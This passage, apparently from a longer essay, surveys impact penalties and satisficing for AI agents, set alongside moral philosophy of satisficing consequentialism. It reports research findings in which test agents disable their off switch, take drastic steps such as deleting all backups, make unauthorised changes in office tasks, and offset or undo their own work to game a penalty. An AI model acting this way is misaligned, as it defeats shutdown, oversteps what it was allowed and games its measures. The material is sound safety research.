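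| 5 | 0 | 15 | 25 | 0 | −2,410 | C: cheaper storage | 35 |
| 25 | 0 | −5 | −15 | −200 | −12,410 | A: do nothing | 0 |

The agent deletes all the backups at any weight below about 0.08 and does nothing at any weight above 20. The weights in between are safe. A company that didn't know these figures could start with a huge weight and lower it until the agent did something useful. The agent would first remove idle machines and then move to cheaper storage, and the company could stop there.

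Armstrong and Levinstein thought this procedure unsafe. A designer might lower the weight a million times while the agent did nothing, and at the next step the agent might skip useful behaviour and become dangerous. This would happen in the cloud bill example if A and E were the only plans, because the agent would switch from one to the other at a weight of 0.18. They also worried that any visible act by an advanced AI might have wide effects, for instance on economic policy. In that case no weight would allow an agent to be both useful and low-impact.

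So the procedure works only if there are modest, useful plans between doing nothing and causing a disaster. Most office jobs have plenty of them, but a designer can't be sure in advance that a task nobody has done before will have any.

### Three ways to measure change

Researchers developed most of the theory in grid worlds, which are tiny simulated rooms where an agent moves one square at a time. In one, a robot has to get past a box to reach its goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it can never be moved again. A slightly longer route pushes the box to the right, where the robot can still move it.

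A simple measure is whether the robot could restore the starting arrangement. This doesn't help here because, after pushing the box right, the robot can push it back but ends up on the other side of the box. Both routes therefore get the maximum penalty, and the robot takes the shorter one.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, instead measured how much harder it had become to reach every possible state of the world:

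penalty = average over all states y of max(R(baseline, y) − R(now, y), 0)

In a predictable world, R(x, y) is γⁿ, where n is the smallest number of steps from x to y and γ is 1 or slightly less. If no path leads from x to y, R is zero. The baseline is usually the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing, though this choice has complications.

Suppose the room has 100 possible arrangements, all reachable at the start, and set γ to 1 so that only permanent losses count. Pushing the box right puts 10 of them out of reach, for a penalty of 0.1, while pushing it into the corner puts 70 out of reach, for a penalty of 0.7. If the goal is worth 50 points, each step loses 1 point and the penalty is multiplied by a weight of 10, the short route of five steps scores 50 − 5 − 7 = 38 and the long route of seven steps scores 50 − 7 − 1 = 42, so the robot takes the long route.

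Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gave the agent a set of auxiliary goals and charged it for changing how well it could achieve them:

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)| ÷ Σ Qᵢ(nothing)

Qᵢ is the most the agent could expect to score on goal i after taking the action, or after doing nothing for one step. Suppose one auxiliary goal is to have the box against the far wall and another is to stand by the door. If the agent does nothing, it could score 0.9 on the first and 0.8 on the second. Pushing the box right lowers the first score to 0.8, for a penalty of 0.1 ÷ 1.7, or about 0.06. Pushing it into the corner lowers the first score to zero, for a penalty of 0.9 ÷ 1.7, or about 0.53.

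AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses so that it can penalise an agent for disabling its off switch. An agent facing shutdown is about to lose nearly all its abilities. Disabling the switch lets it keep them, so a measure that counts only losses would give no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also discourage an agent from making improvements that people want.

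The third measure is a bonus for staying useful. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), the agent imagines that after its current task it will get another one, chosen at random from all the states it might have to bring about. In a predictable world,

bonus = weight × average over future tasks of γ^max(n, n′)

Here n is the number of steps the new task would take from the agent's current position, and n′ is the number it would take if the agent had done nothing so far. Using the larger number means the agent gets no credit for preserving options that would have disappeared anyway. In the box example with γ at 1, the bonus is 0.9 times the weight after pushing the box right and 0.3 times the weight after pushing it into the corner. The gap of 0.6 is the same as under relative reachability, and Krakovna and colleagues proved that the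 two methods create the same incentives in any predictable world. The later version adds a reason to care about reachability, which is that the owner may want something else done next.

### Experiments from 2018 to 2020

In the box world, agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty pushed the box to the right, and agents with the simple restoration penalty pushed it into the corner. The 2020 experiments added harder puzzles in which boxes get in the way as the agent collects coins. Coins vanish when the agent takes them, so no successful agent can restore the starting state. This table gives the average number of side effects per attempt.

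| Method | Vase in the way | Box | Two coins, two boxes | Three coins, three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Bonus for restoring the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | ran out of memory |
| Future tasks, learned | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method worked perfectly wherever it could run. On the hardest puzzle, an agent using the learned version, which estimated the bonus with a small neural network, caused about a third as many side effects as an unpenalised agent.

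The researchers chose the weight differently in the two sets of experiments. In 2018, they tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer wanted. A real designer has no such measure, and wouldn't need a penalty if they did. In 2020, the researchers used the largest weight at which the agent still earned its full task reward, or 90% of it for the learned version. A company could do this because it needs only the visible score, but the method assumes that a harmless plan can earn the full reward. In the cloud bill example, the full reward is a saving of 90, so a company following this rule would lower the weight until the agent deleted the backups.

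Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli tested AUP in five grid worlds, including one with an off switch. A version with a perfect model that planned nine steps ahead passed all five. Relative reachability passed three, and it disabled the off switch because it penalised only losses. The researchers expected relative reachability to pass all five if it used AUP's other design choices, so the comparison is better evidence for those choices than for measuring effects on goals instead of states. A model-free version of AUP also disabled the switch, because it looked only one step ahead.

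The auxiliary goals in these tests were random and contained no information about vases or people. In the box world, five of them were enough. However, the agent never finished its task when the penalty weight was above 1. Finishing ended the episode, which left the agent unable to achieve anything else, so the penalty equalled the full weight and exceeded the reward of 1.

These worlds had a few dozen states each. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. An agent earns points by building or clearing patterns. Disturbing green cells does not affect its score but counts as a side effect. The paper called avoiding side effects "a large and unsolved problem".

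Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, ran AUP on four SafeLife tasks with a single auxiliary goal. The goal came from a small network trained to compress random views of the grid into one number. They compared AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | higher | 28% |
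| Build patterns, with more green cells around | lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Clear red cells | about the same | about 75% |

Surprisingly, the penalised agent caused fewer side effects and also earned more reward. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have helped the agent learn, which is possible because the unpenalised agent had not found the best policy either. The benefit varied a lot between tasks, and they tested the agents on the same levels used for training. The results were again sensitive to the penalty's weight. They used 0.1, but the agent became more cautious at 0.5 and stopped moving altogether at higher settings.

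### Newer ways of setting the weight

Two recent proposals keep AUP's measure, or a similar one, but replace the fixed weight. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks the agent's objectives so that no trade-off can arise. In order of priority, the agent should defer to people, keep its off switch working, tell the truth, have a low impact, and do its task. The low-impact term is AUP adapted for an agent that is unsure about the state of the world.

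The agent still adds up weighted scores, but the weights are so far apart that the higher objective always wins. Let B be the largest size the task score can have, positive or negative, and c the smallest impact penalty that has to count. The condition is then

impact weight > (2B ÷ c) × task weight

because 2B is the most that any choice can gain on the task. With B at 100 and c at 0.01, the impact weight must be more than 20,000 times the task weight.

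Applied to the cloud bill without the other objectives, this ranking always selects plan A, since even removing idle machines makes one unit of change. In Nayebi's full design, the agent would first put the decision to a person. Nayebi proves that in a one-step game the agent always waits for approval instead of acting or switching itself off. A further theorem shows that when an agent learns the five objectives imperfectly, the chance of a safety failure is at most a multiple of the size of the errors. With a ranking, the designer does not have to tune a weight carefully, but the measure matters more because any harmless change it picks up now blocks the work completely.

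Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let the weight move. Several weaker AI models score each possible action, and the penalty is the total difference between their scores for that action and for a safe default. After each action, the system checks whether a violation occurred and updates the weight:

new weight = old weight + step size × (loss − target rate)

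The loss is 1 for a violation, 0 for a safe action, or a value in between. With a step size of 0.1 and a target of 5%, a violation raises the weight by 0.095 and each safe action lowers it by 0.005, so 19 safe actions cancel out one violation. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run violation rate cannot exceed the target, whatever situations the agent meets, if the default is always safe and a large enough weight always makes the agent choose it.

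Tests of the method used text adventure games in which people had labelled the unethical choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 judged its options. In one game the unconstrained player had a violation rate of 21.5% and an average reward of 54.0. With a 15% target, the rate fell to 12.7% and the reward was essentially unchanged at 55.5. A 5% target cut the rate to 6.2% and the reward to 39.5. Always taking the safest option earned 35.0.

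This method is practical for mistakes that a company can tolerate. It is unsuitable for rare catastrophes, as Overman and Bayati acknowledge. Suppose the cloud agent starts at a weight of 20, and only the deletion of all the backups counts as a violation. With the same settings, the weight falls a little after every safe job. After about 4,000 jobs it drops below 0.08 and the agent deletes the backups. The weight then jumps by 0.095, and about 20 jobs later the agent deletes them again. The violation rate still stays within the theorem's 5% limit.

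### Which changes should count?

Armstrong and Levinstein noted that, physically, everything an agent does or fails to do changes the whole future. Some of these changes, such as a slight shift in the position of the president's atoms, don't matter to anyone. An impact measure therefore has to pick out the changes that do matter, and critics object that this requires the knowledge of human values that the penalty was supposed to replace. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, reviewed the earlier proposals and still found a formal definition elusive.

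Relative reachability treats all states alike, which gives strange results. In a house with 20 vases that can't be mended, each whole or broken, breaking any one vase makes half of all the arrangements permanently unreachable. With γ at 1, the penalty is therefore 0.5, whatever the vase is worth. Breaking a second raises the penalty to 0.75, and breaking ten raises it to 0.999. The penalty keeps rising, but each broken vase adds less than the last. An agent that has to break three eggs for an omelette has already made seven eighths of the arrangements unreachable, so breaking a vase as well adds only 0.06.

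AUP's scaling can avoid the shrinking penalty because it divides by what the agent could still achieve, but it doesn't help the agent tell a precious vase from a cheap one. Krakovna and colleagues suggested in 2018 giving some states more weight than others, with the weights learned from human feedback. That would help, but the measure would then depend on a learned model of human preferences, with all the flaws such models have.

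*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes the problem as a game in which a person tells the agent its real goal only later, so until then the agent should stay able to serve a range of plausible goals. The designer still has to choose that range, which is a value judgement, but a much easier one than writing down the right goal. I expect random goals to do well in a grid world, where nearly every goal involves the same few objects.

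 A company's computer systems hold far more objects, most of them unimportant, and random goals would mostly concern things that nobody cares about.

### When the useful plan is the drastic one

Some good plans change a great deal. Suppose the cloud bill example also includes a plan F, which moves everything to a cheaper provider. It saves 90, does no harm and makes 500 units of irreversible change. With a net value of 90, F is the best plan by a wide margin. But F has the same saving and amount of change as E, which deletes the backups, so the two plans have equal penalised scores at every weight, and no weight allows F while forbidding E.

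Armstrong and Levinstein consider an asteroid heading for Earth. A low-impact AI would refuse to help deflect it, since saving the planet is a very large impact. They suggested building two AIs, each calculating one of the two coordinates for aiming a laser. Each AI acts as if the other were switched off, in which case the laser would miss and its own answer would have little impact. With both AIs running, the laser gets both coordinates and hits the asteroid. The scheme fails if either AI can detect that the other is running, and it requires a task that people can split up in this way.

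They also considered exempting the agent's intended output from the penalty. For a system that gives stock market advice, for example, the penalty would exclude the effects of the advice but include those of anything else the system did. This confines the danger to the advice, which could still be harmful. Even so, exempting what people asked for is the natural way to separate F from E, because the company could approve a move to a new provider but would never approve losing its backups.

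### Rules and permissions

AI developers now mostly take this second route. They write down how a model should behave and leave the model to interpret these rules, without a formula for impact. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes a commitment that humanity should control how people use AI and shape its behaviour. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the core of the Model Spec is a "Chain of Command", which sets whose instructions apply when those of OpenAI, developers and users conflict. It also says that when instructions are incomplete, an agent should fill in the details itself while "carefully controlling real-world side effects". Anthropic's constitution for Claude and Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct are the same general kind of document.

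A written rule can use ideas such as permission and carelessness that nobody knows how to put into a formula. But no proof guarantees that the rule will work, and a model may misinterpret it or fail to follow it. Some developers therefore add controls outside the model. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a widely used standard, the Model Context Protocol, that lets software label a tool as read-only or destructive, though the labels are only advisory. Other programs enforce limits by giving each action the fewest privileges it needs, or by blocking actions that are hard to reverse.

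*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often agents go beyond what a user has authorised. The researchers gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task came with a list of permitted changes, and a program checked every change the agent made against the list. For instance, an agent asked to reply to a customer is not permitted to also comment on a linked internal ticket.

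The agents made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 5.5% to 25.9% across the 11 models, although their success rates were similar. Ambiguous requests caused the most trouble. For example, a user might ask the agent to send an email to a colleague when two emails fit the description. The models were instructed to ask in such cases, but they acted without asking in 38.8% of the ambiguous tasks. *Small agents should know what their tools do* similarly found that none of its models learned during training to ask about an ambiguous contact.

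In the paper, 12.8% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. This overstates the problem, because an ambiguous task had no goal to meet and automatically counted as a success. Among the other tasks, the figure was 4.1%. The models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better or worse.

Telling agents to confirm before making changes cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71% in three models, but success rates fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. A company choosing how often its agents must ask faces much the same trade-off as one choosing a penalty weight. It also has to decide what counts as overreach. If only changes visible outside the company count, the overall rate of overreach halves to 7.6%. Three people independently reviewed a sample of the disputed changes. They reached a clear majority on 78, and agreed with the program on 72 of those, but reached no majority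 on some others.

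## Is a good-enough act right when a better one was available?

Designers who tell an AI agent to settle for less than the highest score usually do so because they distrust the score. Moral philosophers have asked whether a person may settle for less than the best even when there is no doubt about what the best is. The question matters most for consequentialism, the family of moral theories in which consequences alone make acts right or wrong. Its standard form requires everyone to do whatever has the best results. Going to the cinema or buying a spare pair of shoes would then be wrong, since the time or money could do more good elsewhere, and many people think this demands too much.

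In *Satisficing Consequentialism* (1984), the philosopher Michael Slote proposed that an act is right if its consequences are good enough. In one of Slote's examples, a poor family's car breaks down at night outside a motel, and the manager offers them a free room. She goes down the list until she finds one in good repair and big enough for them, without checking whether another would suit them better. She hasn't done the best she could for the family, but few people would say she has acted wrongly.

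### Does choosing the worse option need a reason?

Replying to Slote in the same 1984 symposium, Philip Pettit argued that an option's being good enough is a reason to choose it, but not a reason to choose it over a better option, because the better option is good enough too. The fact that the other option is better is a reason to choose that one instead. So someone who knowingly picks the worse option has a reason to choose the better one and no reason to prefer the one they picked.

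The motel manager escapes this criticism because searching takes effort. But if she already had the keys to two free rooms, knew that only one had a working heater, and gave the family the cold one, she would no longer seem blameless. This suggests that the original example supports satisficing as a way of saving search effort, which was Simon's idea, rather than as a standard of rightness. *Willpower Satisficing* (Chappell 2019) describes Simon's version as in effect a means of maximising expected value, and Slote's as the radical view that it can be rational to pick a worse option gratuitously.

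A defender of Slote can reply that some reasons justify a choice without requiring it. A person who has eaten enough can rationally turn down a second dessert they would enjoy. This is plausible when people give up only their own pleasure, but much less so when someone else has to sleep in the cold room. Settling for less also makes sense when there is no best option. If a genie will grant any number of happy years, every request could have been one year longer, so the person has to stop somewhere. This defence doesn't apply to the manager, who has only two rooms to choose from.

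### Preventing good, and getting away with murder

Ben Bradley's *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006) argued that the theory permits people to prevent good for no reason. Suppose an outcome worth 100 counts as good enough, and the outcome will be worth 120 if someone does nothing. The theory permits this person to lower it to 100, even if nobody gains. A comparative threshold, which accepts anything within 20 of the best, permits the same act.

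One possible repair is to require that an act not leave things worse than they were before. A related view, progressive consequentialism, asks people to make the world better. *In Defense of a Version of Satisficing Consequentialism* (Rogers 2010) gives a counterexample to the repair, in which Smith eats a cookie and enjoys it. If he had left the cookie alone, he would have had the same pleasure and other people would have had some too. Eating it leaves the world no worse than before, but Smith has still prevented some good for no reason.

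Tim Mulgan's 2001 objection uses a more dramatic case. Mary is standing on a bridge next to two sandbags and an innocent bystander called Bob. A runaway trolley carrying ten people is heading for a cliff. She has five options, and none requires any sacrifice from her. *You Can’t Get Away With Murder That Easily* (Turri 2005) sets out the results of the four options in which she acts.

| Mary's choice | Passengers who die | Does Bob die? | Total deaths |
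|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | no | 10 |
| Throw the lighter sandbag | 2 | no | 2 |
| Throw Bob | 1 | yes | 2 |
| Shoot Bob, so that his body stops the trolley | 0 | yes | 1 |
| Throw the heavier sandbag | 0 | no | 0 |

Shooting Bob is the second-best option measured by deaths, so any threshold low enough to let Mary throw the lighter sandbag also lets her shoot Bob. A threshold that only the heavier sandbag meets would forbid the murder, but in this case it is the same as requiring the best option.

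Ordinary consequentialism can also require murder, as when killing one person would save five. *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* (Slater 2023) points out that ordinary consequentialists can at least reply that the killing has the best results. A satisficer who permits Mary to shoot Bob can't say this, because the heavier sandbag was better by the satisficer's own standard.

A threshold for results is also a poor way to make morality less demanding. Weber (2025), in *When Enough Is Not Enough*, observes that the value of an outcome often has little to do with how hard it is to bring about. A low threshold therefore lets people skip easy acts that would do enormous good, while under a high one they may have to make a huge sacrifice for a slightly better result. Case (2016), in *Rethinking Demandingness*, denies that satisficing consequentialism is any less demanding than the maximising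 kind.

### Counting the cost to the agent

Most of the repairs allow a person to do less than the best only if doing better would be a burden. Turri did not think it too demanding to require a better outcome when achieving it takes no appreciable sacrifice. Under such a duty, Mary would have to throw the heavier sandbag. Mulgan replied that such theories are not really consequentialist, because they make duties depend on the agent's sacrifice as well as on outcomes.

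In his 2006 article, Bradley considered a rule that excuses people from the best act whenever it would leave them worse off, and rejected it because it permits some selfish acts that seem plainly wrong. Rogers requires the sacrifice to be significant compared with what is at stake. He also lets people forgo very small improvements that take some effort. For example, Trent may stay on a comfortable bench instead of walking to a snack stand for a chocolate bar he would enjoy slightly more than sitting there. Rogers's theory forbids shooting Bob.

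Chappell measures the burden in willpower. On his view, willpower satisficing, an act is permissible if no alternative would do more good while requiring no more willpower than X or the act itself, whichever is greater. X is the most effort that morality can demand in the situation. A person who stays within X must do the most good possible within that limit, and a person who chooses to go beyond it must still do the most good possible with the effort they have chosen. Preventing good for no reason is therefore always wrong.

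Chappell chose willpower rather than losses in wellbeing because an act that takes more willpower doesn't always reduce wellbeing more. Suppose someone sleepwalks to their computer and sets up a large donation. Leaving it in place would cost them as much money as making the donation while awake, but it would probably be easier. Conversely, regular exercise can be hard for a lazy person even though it makes them better off.

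Chappell sets X, the effort required of a person, at the amount they must be willing to make to avoid deserving blame. A selfish person has to try harder than a kind one, because it takes more effort for them to show adequate concern for others. Chappell combines this with a maximising view of reasons, so people still have most reason to do the best act even when a lesser one is permissible. *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good* (Chappell 2020) develops this into a general claim that the main insights of maximising and satisficing theories are compatible.

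He thinks the most serious objection is that the theory leaves little room for personal projects. A person training for a marathon could nearly always use the same willpower to do more good. He tentatively replies that spending effort only on moral causes for a lifetime would itself take a great deal of willpower.

### Slightly more effort, vastly more good

Slater's objection to willpower satisficing uses three options. The first is to do nothing, where nobody is required to help. The second takes five units of effort and produces 10 units of good. The third takes slightly more effort and produces 10,000 units of good. Willpower satisficing permits all three, because each does the most good possible at its level of effort. It would therefore permit the second option even if it involved something terrible, such as a murder that the person could have avoided by trying a little harder.

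Slater accepts that Chappell's theory probably gets Mulgan's original case right. We would blame Mary for refusing to make the small effort of pushing a heavy sandbag, so X is high enough to require it. Slater therefore adapts a case from the philosopher Joe Horton in which two children are about to be crushed by a collapsing building. A passer-by can save one or both, but will lose the use of both arms either way, so it is plausibly permissible to save neither. In Slater's version, saving the second child also means catching a cold, which makes it very slightly harder. Willpower satisficing then permits the passer-by to give up their arms and save only one child.

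Chappell wrote that it should never be permissible to do a little good when slightly more effort would do a huge amount, and that X should vary with the context to ensure this. It is hard to see how X could do so here, because if it is low enough to let the passer-by do nothing, it is too low to require saving both children.

One way to repair the rule is to require the best of the acts that take roughly the same effort. Suppose a donor finds any gift from £50 to £99 about equally hard to give, and £100 harder. Suppose also that £50 saves one child, £100 saves two, and each extra penny does a tiny amount of good. If the donor wants to give £50, they have to give £99, but not the extra pound that would save another child. If they have to repeat the comparison from each new amount, small steps can lead to an enormous demand.

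Weber abandons the ceiling on effort and compares the extra good with the extra burden:

ratio = (good done by the better act − good done by the chosen act) ÷ (burden of the better act − burden of the chosen act)

An act is wrong if some more burdensome alternative has a high enough ratio of extra benefit to extra burden, or if an alternative that is no more burdensome has a better outcome. Suppose a child's life is worth 1,000 units, losing both arms is a burden of 1,000, a cold is a burden of 1, and the required ratio is 10. Saving both children instead of neither has a ratio of about 2, so the passer-by may do nothing. Saving both instead of one adds only the burden of a cold, so the ratio is 1,000 and saving only one is wrong. Unlike willpower satisficing, this rule matches most people's judgement about the case.

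Weber's rule also excuses people from tiny improvements that take some trouble, such as going out in bad weather to give a neighbour some spare flowers. But it sets no upper limit on sacrifice. In another of Weber's examples, a man trapped on a railway line can save himself only by blowing up a train full of people, and under the rule he must let it hit him. The rule could also require a donor to give away almost everything if each €50 saves another life. Weber replies that each gift becomes more of a burden as the donor gets poorer, so the ratio of benefit to burden falls, but accepts that no fixed sacrifice is always too much.

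Slater had earlier considered using a ratio to repair Chappell's theory, and his objection still counts against Weber. Suppose Mary can reach either a gun or a sandbag, but would lose her legs on the way to either. She is therefore permitted to stay where she is. She also hates Bob so much that walking to the sandbag would take far more willpower than walking to the gun. On the numbers above, the sandbag saves one more life than the gun, a benefit of 1,000 units. If her hatred adds more than 100 units of effort, the ratio falls below 10 and she is permitted to shoot Bob. Weber can avoid this result by measuring burdens as losses in wellbeing, but only if resisting her hatred would not also make Mary miserable.

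Chappell's theory deals with malice by raising X until it covers the effort of restraining the malice. This works when leaving people alone would produce a better outcome. But if Mary leaves Bob alone and stays where she is, ten people die, which is worse by consequentialist standards than shooting him. To forbid the murder, the theory would have to raise X until Mary was required to fetch the sandbag. She would then have a duty to give up her legs in a rescue that a kinder person could refuse.

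Slater suggests measuring effort by what a typical person would find hard, which would rule out Mary's excuse, but notes that this gives up part of the reason for caring about willpower. Most people forbid the second-best option here while allowing the worst, and a theory that starts by ranking outcomes has trouble explaining this, however it measures effort.

### Whom does the weaker rule protect?

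Moral satisficing is meant to spare people by limiting how much good morality can demand of them, and it assumes that the measure of good is correct. An AI agent is made to satisfice because its score may be wrong, and the aim is to protect everyone else from that error. The agent deciding what to do about the cloud bill doesn't need relief from moral demands, and if it accepts a smaller saving, the company pays the difference.

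This difference means that the moral repairs don't carry over to machines. Suppose the cloud agent follows Chappell's rule, treats savings as the good, and finds all five plans equally easy. The rule then requires the plan with the largest saving, so the agent deletes all the backups. Chappell accepts that people who could do the most good without effort have to do it, but a capable machine is in this position much more often than a person.

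A designer could apply Weber's rule by counting irreversible change as the burden. Suppose the required ratio is $1,000 saved per unit of change. Moving from plan C (cheaper storage) to plan D (dropping one backup copy) saves another $15,000 for 8 more units, or about $1,900 per unit, so stopping at C is wrong. Moving from D to E (deleting all the backups) saves another $40,000 for 490 more units, or about $80 per unit, so the agent may stop at D. But it may also choose E, because the rule always allows someone to take on an extra burden if this does more good. A person who did so would be generous because they would bear the burden themselves, but here the company bears it. An impact penalty of $1,000 per unit makes the agent choose D.

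### Is it wasteful to give up proxy score?

Bradley's objection is much weaker if the "good" an agent gives up is only a higher proxy score. An agent that takes plan C instead of plan E gives up $55,000 of savings, but leaves the company $945,000 better off once the backups are counted. The choice also has the kind of reason Pettit demands, since the designer has grounds to doubt the highest score.

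Those grounds have to be specific, though. If every score has an error of the same typical size and the true values follow a bell curve, the top-scoring plan still has the highest expected value (see the earlier discussion of Goodhart's law). An agent that passes it over then gives up real value without gaining anything, which was Bradley's complaint. The same happens in the cloud bill example if the agent settles for plan B when C is available, because neither has any hidden harm and C saves $15,000 more.

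Bradley's opponents only permitted this kind of waste, but a target range can require it. Suppose the provider cuts its prices and the company is about to save $70,000 without the agent doing anything. An agent with a target of $30,000 to $60,000 would have to spend at least $10,000 to get back into range. The upper limit is meant to stop the agent from using extreme methods, but good luck can also push savings above it. A designer could avoid this particular problem by applying the limit only to savings that the agent causes.

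The case for satisficing in AI is closer to Simon's than to Slote's. The designer still wants the best real outcome and accepts a lower score to get it. A score that included every hidden harm and was equally reliable for every plan would remove this reason for satisficing, but not Slote's, which is that the best act may be too much to ask of a person.

### When the threshold admits harmful means

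Mulgan's case, by contrast, applies fully to machines. Suppose a robot stands in for Mary and its score is the number of passengers saved. Shooting Bob and throwing the heavier sandbag both score 10, so any threshold that allows one also allows the other. If the threshold is 8, the robot may take any of Mary's four active options. If it chooses among them with equal probability, it kills Bob half the time. A maximiser that breaks ties at random also kills him half the time, so the threshold does nothing to protect Bob and puts some of the passengers at risk.

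Suppose the designer corrects the score to count every death, including Bob's. The maximiser then throws the heavier sandbag every time. A satisficer that accepts up to two deaths still has the same four options and kills Bob half the time. In this example, satisficing is no safer with the flawed score and much more dangerous with the correct one. An upper limit on the score would not help either, because killing Bob never scores higher than throwing the heavier sandbag.

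The case is a weaker objection to an AI design than to a moral theory in one respect. A theory that permits Mary to shoot Bob is mistaken about right and wrong even if nobody in her position would ever do it. A designer also has to consider how likely the agent is to choose each act its rule permits. For the cloud agent with a threshold of $30,000, weighting the acceptable plans by how often engineers choose them cut the chance of deleting the backups from one in three to one in 300, although the rule permitted the deletion with or without the weighting.

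## Better or worse than what?

A rule that accepts any good-enough result needs a threshold, and critics of satisficing say every threshold is arbitrary. Jamieson and Elliot (2009), in *Progressive Consequentialism*, asked why morality should require 20% of the best possible result rather than 19.9% or 20.1%. They proposed that an act is right if its consequences improve the world. They argued that improvement is as natural a standard as maximisation, and that it requires more of people as the world gets better.

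An improvement is always relative to a baseline. Impact penalties need a baseline too, because they penalise change from some other state of affairs. Philosophers and AI researchers have tried several of the same baselines.

### Four baselines for a moral agent

The simplest baseline is the world as it is when the person acts. This works badly if the world is changing for other reasons. If things are about to get much better anyway, a person could do some damage and still leave the world better than they found it. If a catastrophe is coming, they might have to prevent nearly all of it for their action to count as right.

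The cloud bill agent could face the second situation. Suppose the provider is about to raise its prices, adding $60,000 to the bill. Plans B, C and D save at most $50,000, so the bill would still rise. An agent told to leave the bill lower than it found it would have to choose plan E and delete all the backups.

Another baseline is what would have happened if the person had done nothing. The price rise is then part of the baseline, and removing a few idle machines counts as an improvement. Jamieson and Elliot object that this baseline gives moral weight to the difference between acting and not acting, which most consequentialists reject. They also say that if every possible act would make things worse, the rule would require the person to take the least harmful act, even though the obvious answer is to do nothing.

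Jamieson and Elliot therefore prefer to compare the world with how it would have been if the person did not exist. Someone who can't improve on that world should do nothing. This is a weak fix, because someone who does nothing has not improved the world either. Jamieson and Elliot add a clause saying that doing nothing is right in this case, but they could have added the same clause to the previous baseline.

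A naturally kind woman poses a problem for their chosen baseline. If she followed her inclinations, she would make the world two units better than it would be without her, but she still passes the test if she suppresses her kindness and makes it only one unit better. Including her inclinations in the baseline would fix this, but then Gandhi would have to do something remarkable even by his own standards, while the fraudster Bernard Madoff would only have to behave a little better than usual. Using a typical person's behaviour as the baseline would treat them alike, but somebody would have to decide what to expect of a typical person, and that decision could be as arbitrary as the 20%.

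Jamieson and Elliot keep non-existence as the baseline. They reply that suppressing kindness probably takes as much effort as acting on it, and their separate condition forbids doing less good with the same effort. If suppressing it took less effort, they would accept that the woman acts rightly, though she could have done better.

The comparison must also specify a time, because a change can make things worse at first and better later. Moving to a new provider, for example, might raise the bill for three months and then lower it for years. *Consider which direction of change would be an improvement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends asking which small change would help, but acknowledges that it is sometimes worth making things worse on the way to something much better. Jamieson and Elliot mention the problem of timing but set it aside.

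### An absent agent or an idle one?

For an AI agent, a baseline of not existing means that nobody deploys it. Armstrong and Levinstein use this baseline, as do Marklund and colleagues. Most later work compares the agent with one that is switched on but does nothing, which is easier to simulate.

Comparing a plan with an idle agent can give a very different result from comparing it with no agent. If the company had no agent, it would give the cloud bill to an engineer, and the engineers' plans average about $18,000 in net value. Plan B is therefore worth $20,000 more than an idle agent but only about $2,000 more than no agent. Jamieson and Elliot have to make a similar choice about people. They assume that the world keeps every effect the person has already had on it, and that the person's disappearance itself has no effects.

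Marklund and colleagues work through a small grid world in which people gradually move things towards a state they want. If everything stayed as it was when the agent became available, the total value would be about 4.1. If people carried on without the agent, it would be about 7.8. An agent that achieved 6 would therefore do better than leaving everything as it was, but worse than people would have done without it.

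To grade such losses, they use a second reference point called orthogonal value, the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to what people want. In the grid world it is zero, so an agent that achieves 6 has gone 23% of the way from the baseline to catastrophe. They use this rather than the worst possible outcome because an agent with a badly written goal is not trying to cause harm. In their Minecraft example, replacing a city with random blocks would be a catastrophe, but still much better than building the city its designer would hate most.

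### Interference and offsetting

Impact penalties commonly use one of three baselines: the starting state, the state if the agent had done nothing from the start, or the state if it had done nothing at the latest step. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues tested all three in grid worlds for two kinds of bad behaviour.

Interference means blocking a change that the agent did not cause. In one example, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state in which the sushi exists. An agent that is penalised for every departure from the starting state therefore has a reason to take the dish off the belt.

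Offsetting means that an agent undoes its own work. In another world, the belt carries a vase that will break when it falls off the end, and the agent earns 50 points for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the inaction baseline. To avoid the penalty for that departure, the agent can collect its points, then put the vase back on the belt. A cloud agent with the same incentive might move files to cheaper storage, collect its score, and move them back.

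Some impact penalties made the agent behave worse than it did with no penalty. Behaviour in each world was scored from 0 for the bad behaviour to 1 for the best, and without a penalty the agent scored 0.8 on the sushi belt and 0.98 on the vase belt. A relative reachability penalty, which penalises the loss of options, lowered the sushi score to 0 when used with the starting-state baseline. The version that also penalises delays in reaching a state lowered the vase score to 0 when used with the inaction baseline.

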